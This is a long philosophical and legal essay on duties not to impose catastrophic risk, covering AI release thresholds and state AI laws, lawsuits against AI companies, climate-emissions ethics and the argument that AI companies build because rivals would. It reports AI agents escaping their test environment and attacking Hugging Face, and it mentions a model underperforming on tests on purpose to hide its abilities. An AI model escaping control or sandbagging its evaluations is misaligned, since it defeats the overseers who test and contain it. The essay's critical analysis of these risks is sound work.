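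Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, is a more recent example. Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons, which is lower than its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic still released the model, because the lower threshold calls for stronger safeguards rather than a ban. Reaching that threshold also doesn't show how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, so nobody can check the risk against Aaronson's limit or Russell's.

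Häggström objects to relying on such tests for three reasons. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might do badly on a test on purpose to hide what it can do. And a company has to run a model to test it, so the danger begins before anyone has decided whether to release it.

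He admits that no released model had caused a society-wide disaster. But he compares OpenAI's report on GPT-4 to the Manhattan Project's report on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that more research was needed.

His third objection proved the most prescient. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of the agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released these models, so even a perfect test at release would have come too late.

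### Laws that apply before any harm

Two states have passed laws that give AI developers duties concerning catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

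New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law sets a maximum acceptable risk or requires public consent. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this ban. The ban was the closest either state came to a legal duty not to impose catastrophic risk. Even under the ban, a court would have had to decide whether benefits to other people could make a risk reasonable.

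Tort law, which includes the law of negligence, usually imposes liability only after an injury, as in the asbestos case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. In their view, the company could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but a claimant would have to show that the company's conduct caused a particular injury.

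The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful, but it is least effective for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so damages above that amount give it no further reason for caution. Judges also sometimes limit liability when it would be enormous. For these reasons, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

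Nuclear power raised the same problem decades ago. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American reactor operators at the most the industry could insure. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the cap limits what operators pay but not the harm an accident can cause. They argue that discussion of liability for AI should likewise begin when the risks become visible, before a disaster.

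Insurance for AI companies may run out in the same way. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2026 warning to potential investors. The company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk.

Negligence law also doesn't clearly recognize a duty to each person that holds regardless of the benefits to others. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. This reasoning is close to an expected-value calculation, and a company could try to use it to defend a risky release by arguing that further precautions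 would have cost more than they were worth. The case also helps people who want stricter standards, because it means a company can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the events of July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its safety practices. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed protections while testing its models, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The company says it learned it had lost control only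 when Hugging Face told it days later.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 incidents. OpenAI says it is isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also says the July incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

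This was real harm, but it was minor compared with what the state fears. Much of its complaint concerns danger. The state argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself against AI companies' unsafe experiments, and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". It is suing for unfair business practices and for public nuisance, which Xinhua describes as interference with rights that a community shares. These claims suit an argument about danger better than negligence would, because the state doesn't have to find a person whom the agents injured.

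Florida took a more traditional approach in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit includes claims for negligence and strict liability, as well as public nuisance. The suit cites violence that has already occurred, including a mass shooting at Florida State University whose accused gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT.

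Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each one. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, although a court might count violations differently. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter far more.

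The case has barely begun, and California has not yet had to prove its allegations. In his 22 November newsletter, Bonta accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Even if the state wins, the ruling may not settle when a company is allowed to release a dangerous model, because the complaint mainly concerns development and testing.

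Another lawsuit, filed four days earlier in the same court, does address releases. Four nonprofit groups are asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. They cite attacks that AI agents have already carried out and the companies' own warnings that AI could kill everyone. If they won, the court would bar the companies from imposing a catastrophic risk before any catastrophe had happened, whatever the expected benefits.

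Private parties can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, and a risk of extinction is not a loss of that kind. The nonprofits therefore say the companies have already harmed them by forcing them to divert resources from their other work.

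## Greenhouse gas emissions: a risk to which everyone adds a little

When a company releases a dangerous AI model, it is clear who created the danger, but climate change has billions of contributors, whose emissions mix in the same atmosphere. According to the University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems' *Carbon Footprint* (2026), the average American's emissions in 2023 were equivalent to 17.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 6.6 tonnes for the average person worldwide. The average American was therefore responsible for roughly one three-billionth of that year's global emissions.

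Climate change will kill people through heat, floods, hunger and disease, and it has a small chance of destroying civilisation. If people have a duty not to impose such a risk, somebody must be breaking it. But every emitter can say that the danger would be practically the same without them.

### Torturers and Sunday drivers

Parfit made this problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case about a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. As the New Statesman retells it, a torturer who turns one victim's dial from 1 to 1,000 causes agony and obviously acts wrongly. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

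Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, defended someone who takes a gas-guzzling car out on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He argued that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any climate harm, and that nobody could trace a storm or a drought back to it. He considered a series of moral principles and found none that obliges the driver to stay at home. He accepted that staying at home might still be admirable and that governments may have a duty to act, but denied that this duty passes to their citizens. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defended the same view against later objections and argued that a drive could at most make some harm happen a fraction of a second earlier.

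Parfit originally thought that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together, but he withdrew that explanation in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988). He imagined a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday and tries the button. The dials are already halfway up, and his uncle says that lightning turned them up and that no other torturer is at work. Parfit thought it could make no moral difference whether this was true. Pressing the button does the same thing to the victims either way, so the wrong must lie in the effects of that one act, added up over all the victims.

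He recommended imagining that all the tiny effects of an act fell on one person. A torturer who turns a thousand dials one step each does as much harm as one who turns a single dial a thousand steps, though the second may be a crueller person.

This argument works only if pain can get worse without the victim noticing, which many people doubt. That doubt doesn't apply to climate change, because drowning in a flood is a noticeable harm.

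Some acts really do make no difference. In another of Parfit's examples, people pour pints of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Once the cart is full, adding another pint only makes a pint overflow. Emissions would be like this if the damage had already reached its limit, but it hasn't. Broome (2024) argues in the abstracts in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* that total harm is roughly proportional to total emissions.

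### The expected harm of a drive

Broome, a philosopher who helped write a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, calls people who think one person's emissions are harmless "individual denialists". In *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, Bakshi (2023) reconstructs Broome's argument against them. Because the weather is chaotic, a drive this Sunday will completely change where typhoons form and who catches cholera a few decades from now, so it will cause some deaths and prevent others. Nobody can know whether the drive will do good or harm overall, but its expected effect is harmful because extra carbon dioxide makes the climate worse on average.

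It doesn't matter if the harm comes in sudden steps. State of the Planet, the Columbia Climate School's news site, reports an estimate by the researcher Daniel Bressler that an extra million tonnes of emissions would kill 226 people. Suppose they would all die in one flood, and that one tonne among the million would trigger it, though nobody knows which. Each tonne then has an expected harm of

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 226 = 0.000226\ \text{deaths}$$

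This is the same as if each death had its own separate trigger.

Nolt (2011), in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, made one of the first estimates of the harm done by one person's emissions. As Kawall (2011) explains in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, Nolt estimated that an American born in 1960 would be responsible for about one two-billionth of all the emissions that will have contributed to climate change by 2040. He then assumed that climate change would kill or seriously harm two billion people over the next thousand years. That American's share of the casualties would be one person, or more if the total were higher. Nolt concluded that the average American is responsible for the suffering or death of one or two people.

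Later estimates are lower. IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person* gives Bressler's figure as one death for every 4,434 tonnes, or about 3.5 American lifetimes of emissions. That implies about 1,270 tonnes per lifetime. A 25-mile drive in a large car emits roughly 14 kilograms. If each casualty loses 40 years of life, the estimates imply the following:

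| Estimate | Harm from an average American's lifetime emissions | Expected loss of life from one drive |
|---|---|---|
| Nolt | Suffering or death of one or two people | 4 to 8 hours |
| Bressler | 0.29 deaths | About 1 hour |
| Broome, if the world responds very weakly | 6 or 7 years of life | 35 to 41 minutes |
| Broome, if the world responds moderately strongly | Half a year of life | 3 minutes |

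The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest, partly because Nolt looks a thousand years ahead and counts suffering as well as death, whereas Bressler counts only deaths in this century. Bressler also assumes warming of 4.1°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, which is a pessimistic forecast. But even 3 minutes is more than nothing, and it fits Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's remark about fractions of a second, since it comes to about 22 billionths of a second each when spread over 8 billion people.

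Kawall doubts that such sums mean anything. He points out that giving one person a lethal dose of poison is murder, whereas dividing the dose among two billion people would harm hardly anyone. This is true if they have swallowed no other poison. Suppose, though, that billions of other poisoners have already given them various amounts, so that some are very close to a fatal dose. Adding one two-billionth of a dose to each person may well push somebody over the limit, and if the existing doses are spread evenly between zero and fatal, the expected number of deaths is one. Emissions, as Kawall recognises, do their harm in combination with other people's, so the comparison with a single dose fails.

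Bakshi's main objection is that Broome's argument would also forbid unnecessary breathing, since people exhale carbon dioxide. The usual reply is that this carbon came from plants, which will absorb it again. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use that reply, because Broome cares only about expected harm. But it seems he can, since a breath that adds no carbon to the atmosphere in the long run has roughly zero expected climate harm. Bakshi also argues that staying at home changes the weather too, so the driver does wrong either way. But staying at home only changes who will be harmed, while driving also raises the expected amount of harm.

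None of the estimates in the table includes the chance that climate change will end civilisation. Suppose that another trillion tonnes of emissions would add a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, which is 80 million expected deaths. If the risk rises in proportion to emissions, the average American's lifetime emissions account for about 0.1 of these deaths, or a third as many as in Bressler's estimate.

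### What each victim could object to

Broome concludes that each rich person's emissions are an injustice. He adds that hardly any rich people have an excuse, because avoiding a tonne of emissions costs them far less than the harm that tonne would do.

An injustice has to be done to somebody. In a lecture on climate change, Broome imagines Sarah, who will be alive in 150 years and have a poor life because of today's emissions. She can't complain that people alive today owed her a better life, because if they had cut their emissions, different children would have been born and she would never have existed. The duty of justice can therefore cover only part of the harm, mainly the part that falls on people already alive. That part may still be large, since heat is most dangerous to the old, and people who will be old in 2080 are young adults today.

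Even they can hardly object to a single drive, because nobody can reasonably complain about losing 22 billionths of a second. If we compared complaints one by one, we would permit the drive even if it took hours of life in total. But Scanlon's test applies to principles, so what matters is how much people would lose if everyone had permission to drive for fun. If all 8 billion people took such a drive every Sunday, each year of driving would shorten people's lives by an average of 2.5 hours at Broome's lower estimate, and about 33 hours at his higher one.

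Many people would accept losing 2.5 hours in return for 52 Sundays out, and some would accept losing 33 hours. People who have no car have a stronger complaint. If only a billion people drove, someone without a car would lose 19 minutes a year at the lower estimate and get nothing in return. People in hot, poor countries would lose more. Drivers can answer the complaint by paying to remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, which Broome thinks would fulfil their duty of justice.

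### Taking part in what a group does

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz instead argues that people are accountable for the harm a group does if they intentionally take part, whether or not their own part makes a difference. His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 8,000 airmen. Each airman knowingly joined in destroying the city, though one fewer would not have saved it.

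Kutz's view explains cases that expected harm does not. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, each knowing for certain that the other is about to fire. Neither shortens the victim's life. Parfit concluded that neither shot harms the victim in the sense that matters morally, and that if the gunmen had no agreement, their guilt depends on why they fired. Kutz can say that they killed him together.

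The idea of complicity is harder to apply to drivers, because a person driving to the beach isn't trying to contribute to anything that other drivers are doing. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* argues that the word "complicity" is still apt, even though people mean no harm by driving and can't be active members of their society without using its energy systems. But if people can't avoid using these systems, their use is a weak basis for blame.

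Parfit's draft raises the further difficulty that identifying the group that warms the planet requires picking out the people whose acts contribute to the warming, which means returning to the effects of single acts. Kutz's view therefore seems best suited to people who join an organised enterprise, such as a bomber crew or perhaps the staff of an oil company. Expected harm better explains what is wrong with a needless drive.

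### Ten farmers and a dam

Both replies concern what each person does wrong. But even a person who emits nothing leaves the danger almost unchanged. Removing it takes a great many people, so it is unclear who has a duty to do so.

Suppose ten farmers store water behind the same old dam. The dam has a 10% chance of bursting this winter and drowning 100 villagers, so the expected number of deaths is 10. If at least six farmers drained their water, the dam would be safe, but if five or fewer did, the risk would stay the same. Draining is cheap, and the farmers have never met.

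A farmer who drains her water makes a difference only if exactly five of the other nine do so too. If each of them is as likely to drain as not, the chance of this is

$$\binom{9}{5}\left(\tfrac12\right)^9=\frac{126}{512}\approx 25\%$$

so draining saves about 2.5 lives in expectation. If each of the others has only a 10% chance of draining, the figure is 0.008 lives, which is still about four months of life. But if she is sure that the others will do nothing, it is zero. All ten farmers could reason in this way, all be right about the others, and leave the village to drown. If there is a duty to make the dam safe, it can't come only from the effects of one farmer's choice.

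Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act as a group. In her best-known case, several strangers watch one person beat another to death, though two or more of them could easily have stopped it. They are at fault for not acting if it is obvious what they should do, and may be at fault for not organising themselves to decide if it isn't. On her view, the ten farmers can be to blame for the flood even though they were never a group in the ordinary sense.

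In *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, Petersson (2007) reports Stanley Bates's objection that the groups in Held's examples all have at least an informal way of making decisions. Petersson's own worry is about whom to include. If a man dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted, every pair of people who failed to lift it is equally involved in his death, but most of those pairs had never heard of him. Petersson would therefore blame people together only if they thought of themselves as part of a unit and this explains what they did. That could include farmers who think "we are leaving the water where it is", but not farmers who have never thought about the others.

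Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), argues that unorganised people cannot hold a duty together, because only an agent can have a duty and ten strangers are not an agent. Each farmer instead has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can decide and act, for example by proposing a meeting. Once the farmers have an association with a way of voting, the association has a duty to make the dam safe, and its members have duties to carry out its decision.

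Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, thinks this leaves too much out. She describes a real accident, filmed in 2011, in which a motorcyclist lay under a burning car. A few passers-by tried to lift the car and failed, until eight of them lifted it together. They were not an organised group, but they clearly could save him, and she thinks they had a joint duty to do so. If they had all walked away, we would blame them for failing to save him. Yet if each person had only an individual duty to help with the lifting, nobody had a duty to save him that we could blame them for breaking.

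On her account, people have joint duties only if they can knowingly act together, each intending to do their part because they believe the others intend to do theirs. Since the farmers have never met, they may not yet be able to do this. Their first duties would then be to find out whether they can act together and, if not, to make it possible. In practice, she and Collins would both have the farmers go and talk to each other.

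In *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014), Gunnar Björnsson proposes a weaker condition, that people can share an obligation if they would bring about the result by all caring as much as they should. If the ten farmers cared properly about the village, they would ask about one another's plans and drain the water. They therefore share an obligation to make the dam safe, even before any of them has approached the others.

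The three views differ if one farmer, Ana, visits the other nine and they refuse to meet. All three philosophers can excuse Ana and criticise the nine. But Collins would say the nine failed only to organise, because no association ever existed that could have had a duty to protect the village. Björnsson would say the ten together did have that duty, and failed to fulfil it because of the nine. Schwenkenbecher could agree with him if the farmers could have acted together once Ana had told them about the danger.

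Björnsson's answer seems better from the villagers' point of view. Their complaint is that the farmers put them in danger of drowning, and it would be odd to tell them that they can object only to a missed meeting. The farmers also created the danger, unlike the passers-by at the burning car. Schwenkenbecher assumes for the sake of argument that duties to help are as strict as duties not to harm, but the villagers' complaint doesn't depend on that assumption.

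Collins's view is more useful for deciding what to do about climate change. Eight billion people can't coordinate the way eight passers-by can, and Schwenkenbecher herself concludes that random groups rarely acquire joint duties. But individuals can support institutions able to limit everyone's emissions. Kawall also recommends political action, and worries that calculations like Nolt's encourage people to avoid doing harm themselves while doing little to change society.

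### Small countries in court

States are organised and can make decisions, so all these philosophers can agree that states have duties. But each state is again one of nearly 200 contributors, and most can say that their share is tiny.

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued to make the Dutch government cut the country's emissions faster. The Netherlands emitted about 0.5% of the world's greenhouse gases, and the government argued that this share was too small to matter. On 20 December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to reduce emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It held that every country must do its part and that no reduction is negligible. To keep warming below a given level, the world can emit only a limited amount more, and every tonne uses up some of what remains.

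This reasoning is close to Broome's, because it holds that even a small contribution has an effect. The judges also relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. They held that these rights cover dangers that may take decades to materialise, so the government's duty didn't depend on anyone having been harmed yet. The effect of each tonne doesn't determine how much a country must cut, so for that the court used a widely accepted target for developed countries as a group, a cut of 25% to 40%, and held the Netherlands to the lower figure.

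The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar plea in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought by an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members. Older women are especially likely to die in heatwaves. On 9 April 2024, the court ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a national limit on its total emissions. The judges rejected the argument that one state's action would be too small to matter. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and the women did not have to prove that events would have turned out differently if Switzerland had acted.

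However, the court allowed only the association to bring the climate complaint. The four women could not, because none had shown that she was exposed intensely enough to count as a victim. The judges were reluctant to let everyone sue over a danger that affects everyone. This is awkward for the idea that people owe a duty to each person they endanger, because it makes the duty harder for any one person to enforce the more widely the risk is shared.

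In July 2025, the International Court of Justice found unanimously, in an advisory opinion, that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, even though the harm results from many states' emissions together. The judges thought it scientifically possible to work out each state's past and present contribution. A state that suffers damage may hold any state that has broken its obligations responsible, without having to pursue them all. To get compensation, it would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its own losses. The opinion isn't binding, and the court did not decide how much any country owes.

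### Whose asbestos fibres?

English judges had already faced that causal problem on a smaller scale. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, which causes a cancer called mesothelioma, usually decades after a worker breathes it in. A claimant normally has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's negligence, but medical experts could not tell whose fibres had started the cancer. If two employers were equally likely to be responsible, a worker could not prove his case against either, and he would get nothing even though someone had certainly wronged him.

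The House of Lords thought this unjust and made an exception. An employer was liable if its negligence had materially increased the risk of the disease, and had to pay full compensation, although it could then try to recover part of it from the other employers.

In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords decided by four to one that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had added. Mr Barker had breathed asbestos while working for two companies, one of which was insolvent, and while he was self-employed. Suppose a worker spent 10 years with one employer, 6 with a second and 4 with a third, in equally dusty conditions, and his damages are £200,000. Under *Barker*, the first two employers owe £100,000 and £60,000. If the third has gone bankrupt and has no insurer, the worker's family loses the remaining £40,000. Under the earlier rule, they could get the whole £200,000 from the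 first employer.

Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma within three months, so that families could again recover everything from one employer. The dispute was about who should bear the loss when a wrongdoer can't pay. It seems right that another wrongdoer should bear it rather than the victim, but Parliament's rule would be very harsh on small emitters. A country that produced 0.5% of the world's emissions would owe 100% of the damage and have to recover 99.5% of it from everyone else, whereas under *Barker* it would owe only 0.5%.

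*Barker* divides liability the way Nolt divides climate casualties, by multiplying the total harm by each contributor's share of the risk. But the employers had to pay only because the workers had fallen ill. A year later, the men in the pleural plaques case, who had been put at risk but had no disease, received no compensation.

A German court has since considered whether an emitter can be liable for its share of a climate danger that hasn't yet materialised. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lives below a glacial lake that could flood his house as the ice melts. He sued the energy company RWE for about 0.4% of the cost of protecting his town, which matched RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay such a share, even though many others had contributed. He lost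 because the court put the chance of a flood reaching his house at about 1% over 30 years, which it considered too low.

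## AI companies that build because others would

The Dutch government argued that the country's emissions were too small to matter. Some AI companies go further and claim that the world would be more dangerous if they stopped building AI. They believe AI could kill everyone, but they expect less careful rivals to build it anyway.

Anthropic is the clearest example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that its founders thought a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. The company would publish its safety methods, and its good reputation would attract researchers, which would push competitors to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top". In a statement quoted by Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without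 starting the wider debate it thinks is missing.

### The difference one company makes

According to this replacement argument, what matters is how much a company changes the total chance of disaster. Let p_in be that chance if the company takes part and p_out the chance if it stays out. The company then lowers the risk by

$$\Delta=p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{in}}$$

If Δ is positive, taking part makes everyone safer, however bad p_in is.

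Suppose two companies, Careful and Hasty, could each build superintelligence, and whichever does so first decides what happens to everyone. Careful's AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and Hasty's a 30% chance. If both try, each is equally likely to be first, so the chance that everyone dies is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

| Chance that everyone dies | Hasty builds | Hasty stops |
|---|---|---|
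| **Careful builds** | 20% | 10% |
| **Careful stops** | 30% | 0% |

If Hasty will build regardless, Careful lowers the risk by 10 percentage points by joining the race, which saves 800 million lives in expectation. But the race still causes 1.6 billion expected deaths, which the two companies could avoid by both stopping. The expected-value rule can therefore require Careful to join a race that the same rule would require the two companies, acting together, to call off.

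The argument doesn't justify Hasty's joining the race, because Hasty raises the total risk whatever Careful does. But Hasty's managers may not know that their company is the hasty one. If each company believes that its own AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and its rival's has a 30% chance, both will join and think they are justified, though at least one of them is wrong about the risks. With more companies, each equally likely to be first, a company lowers the risk by joining only if it is safer than the average of the others, which can't be true of all of them.

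Careful may also make Hasty more dangerous by competing with it. If Hasty would test for longer without a rival, cutting its own risk to 15%, then Careful raises the total risk from 15% to 20% by joining. Amodei thinks a leading company has the most influence over its competitors' safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Finally, Hasty might also stop if Careful does. If q is the chance that Hasty continues, the risk after Careful stops is 30% × q, so joining is safer only if q is more than two-thirds. Some critics of Anthropic think that closing such a valuable business for fear of causing human extinction would shock the public and other companies' employees. Nobody has tried this, so any estimate of q is mostly guesswork.

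### Safer for everyone, but still dangerous

If the original figures are right, Careful can justify to each person its decision to join. Someone with 40 years left gains 4 years of life expectancy when the risk falls from 30% to 20%, and nobody loses. Comparing people's complaints one by one therefore leads to the same choice as the expected-value rule.

A duty not to endanger people oneself could still forbid Careful from joining. Joining creates a 5% chance that Careful's own AI will kill everyone, and lowers the chance that Hasty's will from 30% to 15%. Careful would therefore impose 5 percentage points of risk to prevent 15. If imposing a risk is more than three times as bad as failing to prevent one of the same size, Careful should stay out. The earlier examples used a factor of 100, which is far above that threshold.

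Whether any such factor should apply here is debatable. On Unruh's view it would not, because Careful lowers everyone's risk by joining. The factor was more convincing when one person bore the danger and another got the benefit. But people also have a complaint against the two companies together, because by not stopping they shorten the life of someone with 40 years left by an expected 8 years. Careful can't answer that complaint just by pointing out that Hasty is worse.

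### Working for a company that might kill everyone

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In a public explanation that November, he said he thought the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He added in a footnote that ideally no single government or international project would be in that position either, though he was less sure this was achievable if anyone ever builds superintelligence.

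He also did not think that the medical and economic benefits of AI justified the danger. He thought even selfish people would probably do better if companies delayed superintelligence by at least a few years to make it safer. In his view, the only viable defence of trying to build it was that somebody else might do so anyway.

Carlsmith nevertheless thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. It could study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. He expected this to outweigh its contribution to the race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. The industry looked worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he noted that this comparison has to account for what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead.

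He also argued that someone could be right to work for a company that did more harm than good. In another footnote, he accepted that a new employee usually strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He didn't try to settle in detail the further question of whether taking such a job is compatible with people's duties. He relied on a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knew at AI companies were right to work there.

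That intuition is plausible for someone who spends all day looking for ways models go wrong, but less so for someone who makes them more capable. Carlsmith's job is somewhere in between, since a better-behaved Claude is also a better product. An intuition about people one knows is weak evidence in any case. On Kutz's view of complicity, Carlsmith would share accountability for what Anthropic does even if his own work made it safer. Carlsmith himself wrote something similar, that everyone who joins should face the fact that the company might help cause human extinction.

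Financial interests make these judgements harder to trust. Employees who own shares in an AI company stand to lose money if it gives up revenue for safety. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for the time being but acknowledged that they created a conflict of interest.

Carlsmith also answered an objection that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. On this view, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every company to follow, and stop. He replied that some competitors intend to continue building whatever anyone else does. Anthropic's choice doesn't influence theirs, so he saw little reason for it to act as though they would follow its example.

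### Camp guards and disarmament

In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looks for a general rule that would settle such cases. He describes a quarrel among people who fear AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race, while others want governments to pause or ban AI research. Each group worries that the other is breaking a deontological bar, a rule that people should not break even to achieve something good.

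His example of such a rule is the one against assassination. An assassin who expects to improve the world is probably mistaken. Even a brilliant forecaster who is right should refrain, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to refrain. This reasoning applies well to AI companies, since each may be wrong to think itself the careful one.

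The case against supporting an AI company that builds because others would rests on a comparison with concentration camps. Somebody asked in a Twitter poll whether people would become a camp guard if they could get away with being 90% as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be slightly better off, but most people feel they should refuse. Supporting a company with an 80% chance of ending the world because its rival has a 90% chance looks similar.

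Alexander first tries the rule that people should act as if everyone would do the same. It forbids assassination, but it also implies that Ukraine should abolish its army, because it would be wonderful if every country did. If only Ukraine did, the result would be disastrous. So he tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, because other countries have armies, and it still forbids assassination, even though assassinations sometimes happen.

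This second rule is too weak. Many people post mildly misleading things online, so no working norm forbids it, and the rule would let Alexander exaggerate the merits of a good charity on his blog, which he thinks he shouldn't do. His final version forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm has broken down so that anyone who keeps to it will lose to an enemy who doesn't. That exception lets Ukraine have an army, since it would lose a war without one, but it doesn't let Alexander exaggerate, since other bloggers' exaggerations won't ruin him.

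He thinks this rule allows people to support the more responsible AI companies, because the norm against doing so has already collapsed in an industry with tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks it also allows the campaigners' work, because mass politics has few working norms to break, though their opponents worry about populist allies, empty slogans and violent hangers-on. But he notices that the rule would also let someone take the job as a camp guard, and he doesn't find a way to forbid that without also requiring Ukraine to disarm.

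He doesn't consider how these cases differ in who gets hurt. Ukraine's army mainly endangers the soldiers invading the country, whereas a guard brutalises prisoners who threaten nobody. An AI company that stays in the race endangers 8 billion people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with its competitors. An exception for self-defence would therefore cover Ukraine but not the guard, and probably not the company. It could still allow someone to take the guard's job to smuggle prisoners out, which is closer to how Carlsmith sees safety work.

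### Whether the rule depends on what people believe

One reply to Alexander is that supporting an AI company is wrong, if at all, because the company might cause a catastrophe, so the rule should bind only those who believe that it might. On this view, a critic of an engineer who thinks AI is safe should argue that the engineer is mistaken about the danger, rather than accuse the engineer of breaking a moral rule.

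This reply has some force, because people can act only on what they believe. But if only beliefs mattered, a company could escape the duty by never investigating its own products, and a Russian roulette player who hadn't checked the revolver would be innocent. The duty seems to depend instead on what people ought to believe given the evidence they have or could easily get, which is roughly how negligence law works. The reply wouldn't help Carlsmith or Amodei anyway, because Carlsmith believes the danger is serious and Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at one in four.

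### Murderers, surgeons and a drunk driver

People who work on AI safety have also argued online about whether having rivals makes any moral difference. One side holds that building a machine that could kill everyone is plainly forbidden, and that other people's wrongdoing doesn't change this. By this reasoning, if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to work.

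The other side replies that Bob will live if nobody attacks him, whereas everyone may die even if a particular company stops. It compares the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. It agrees that a company would be highly reckless if only that company could build the machine, because stopping would then remove the danger completely. But it thinks a company with rivals should do whatever lowers the total risk the most.

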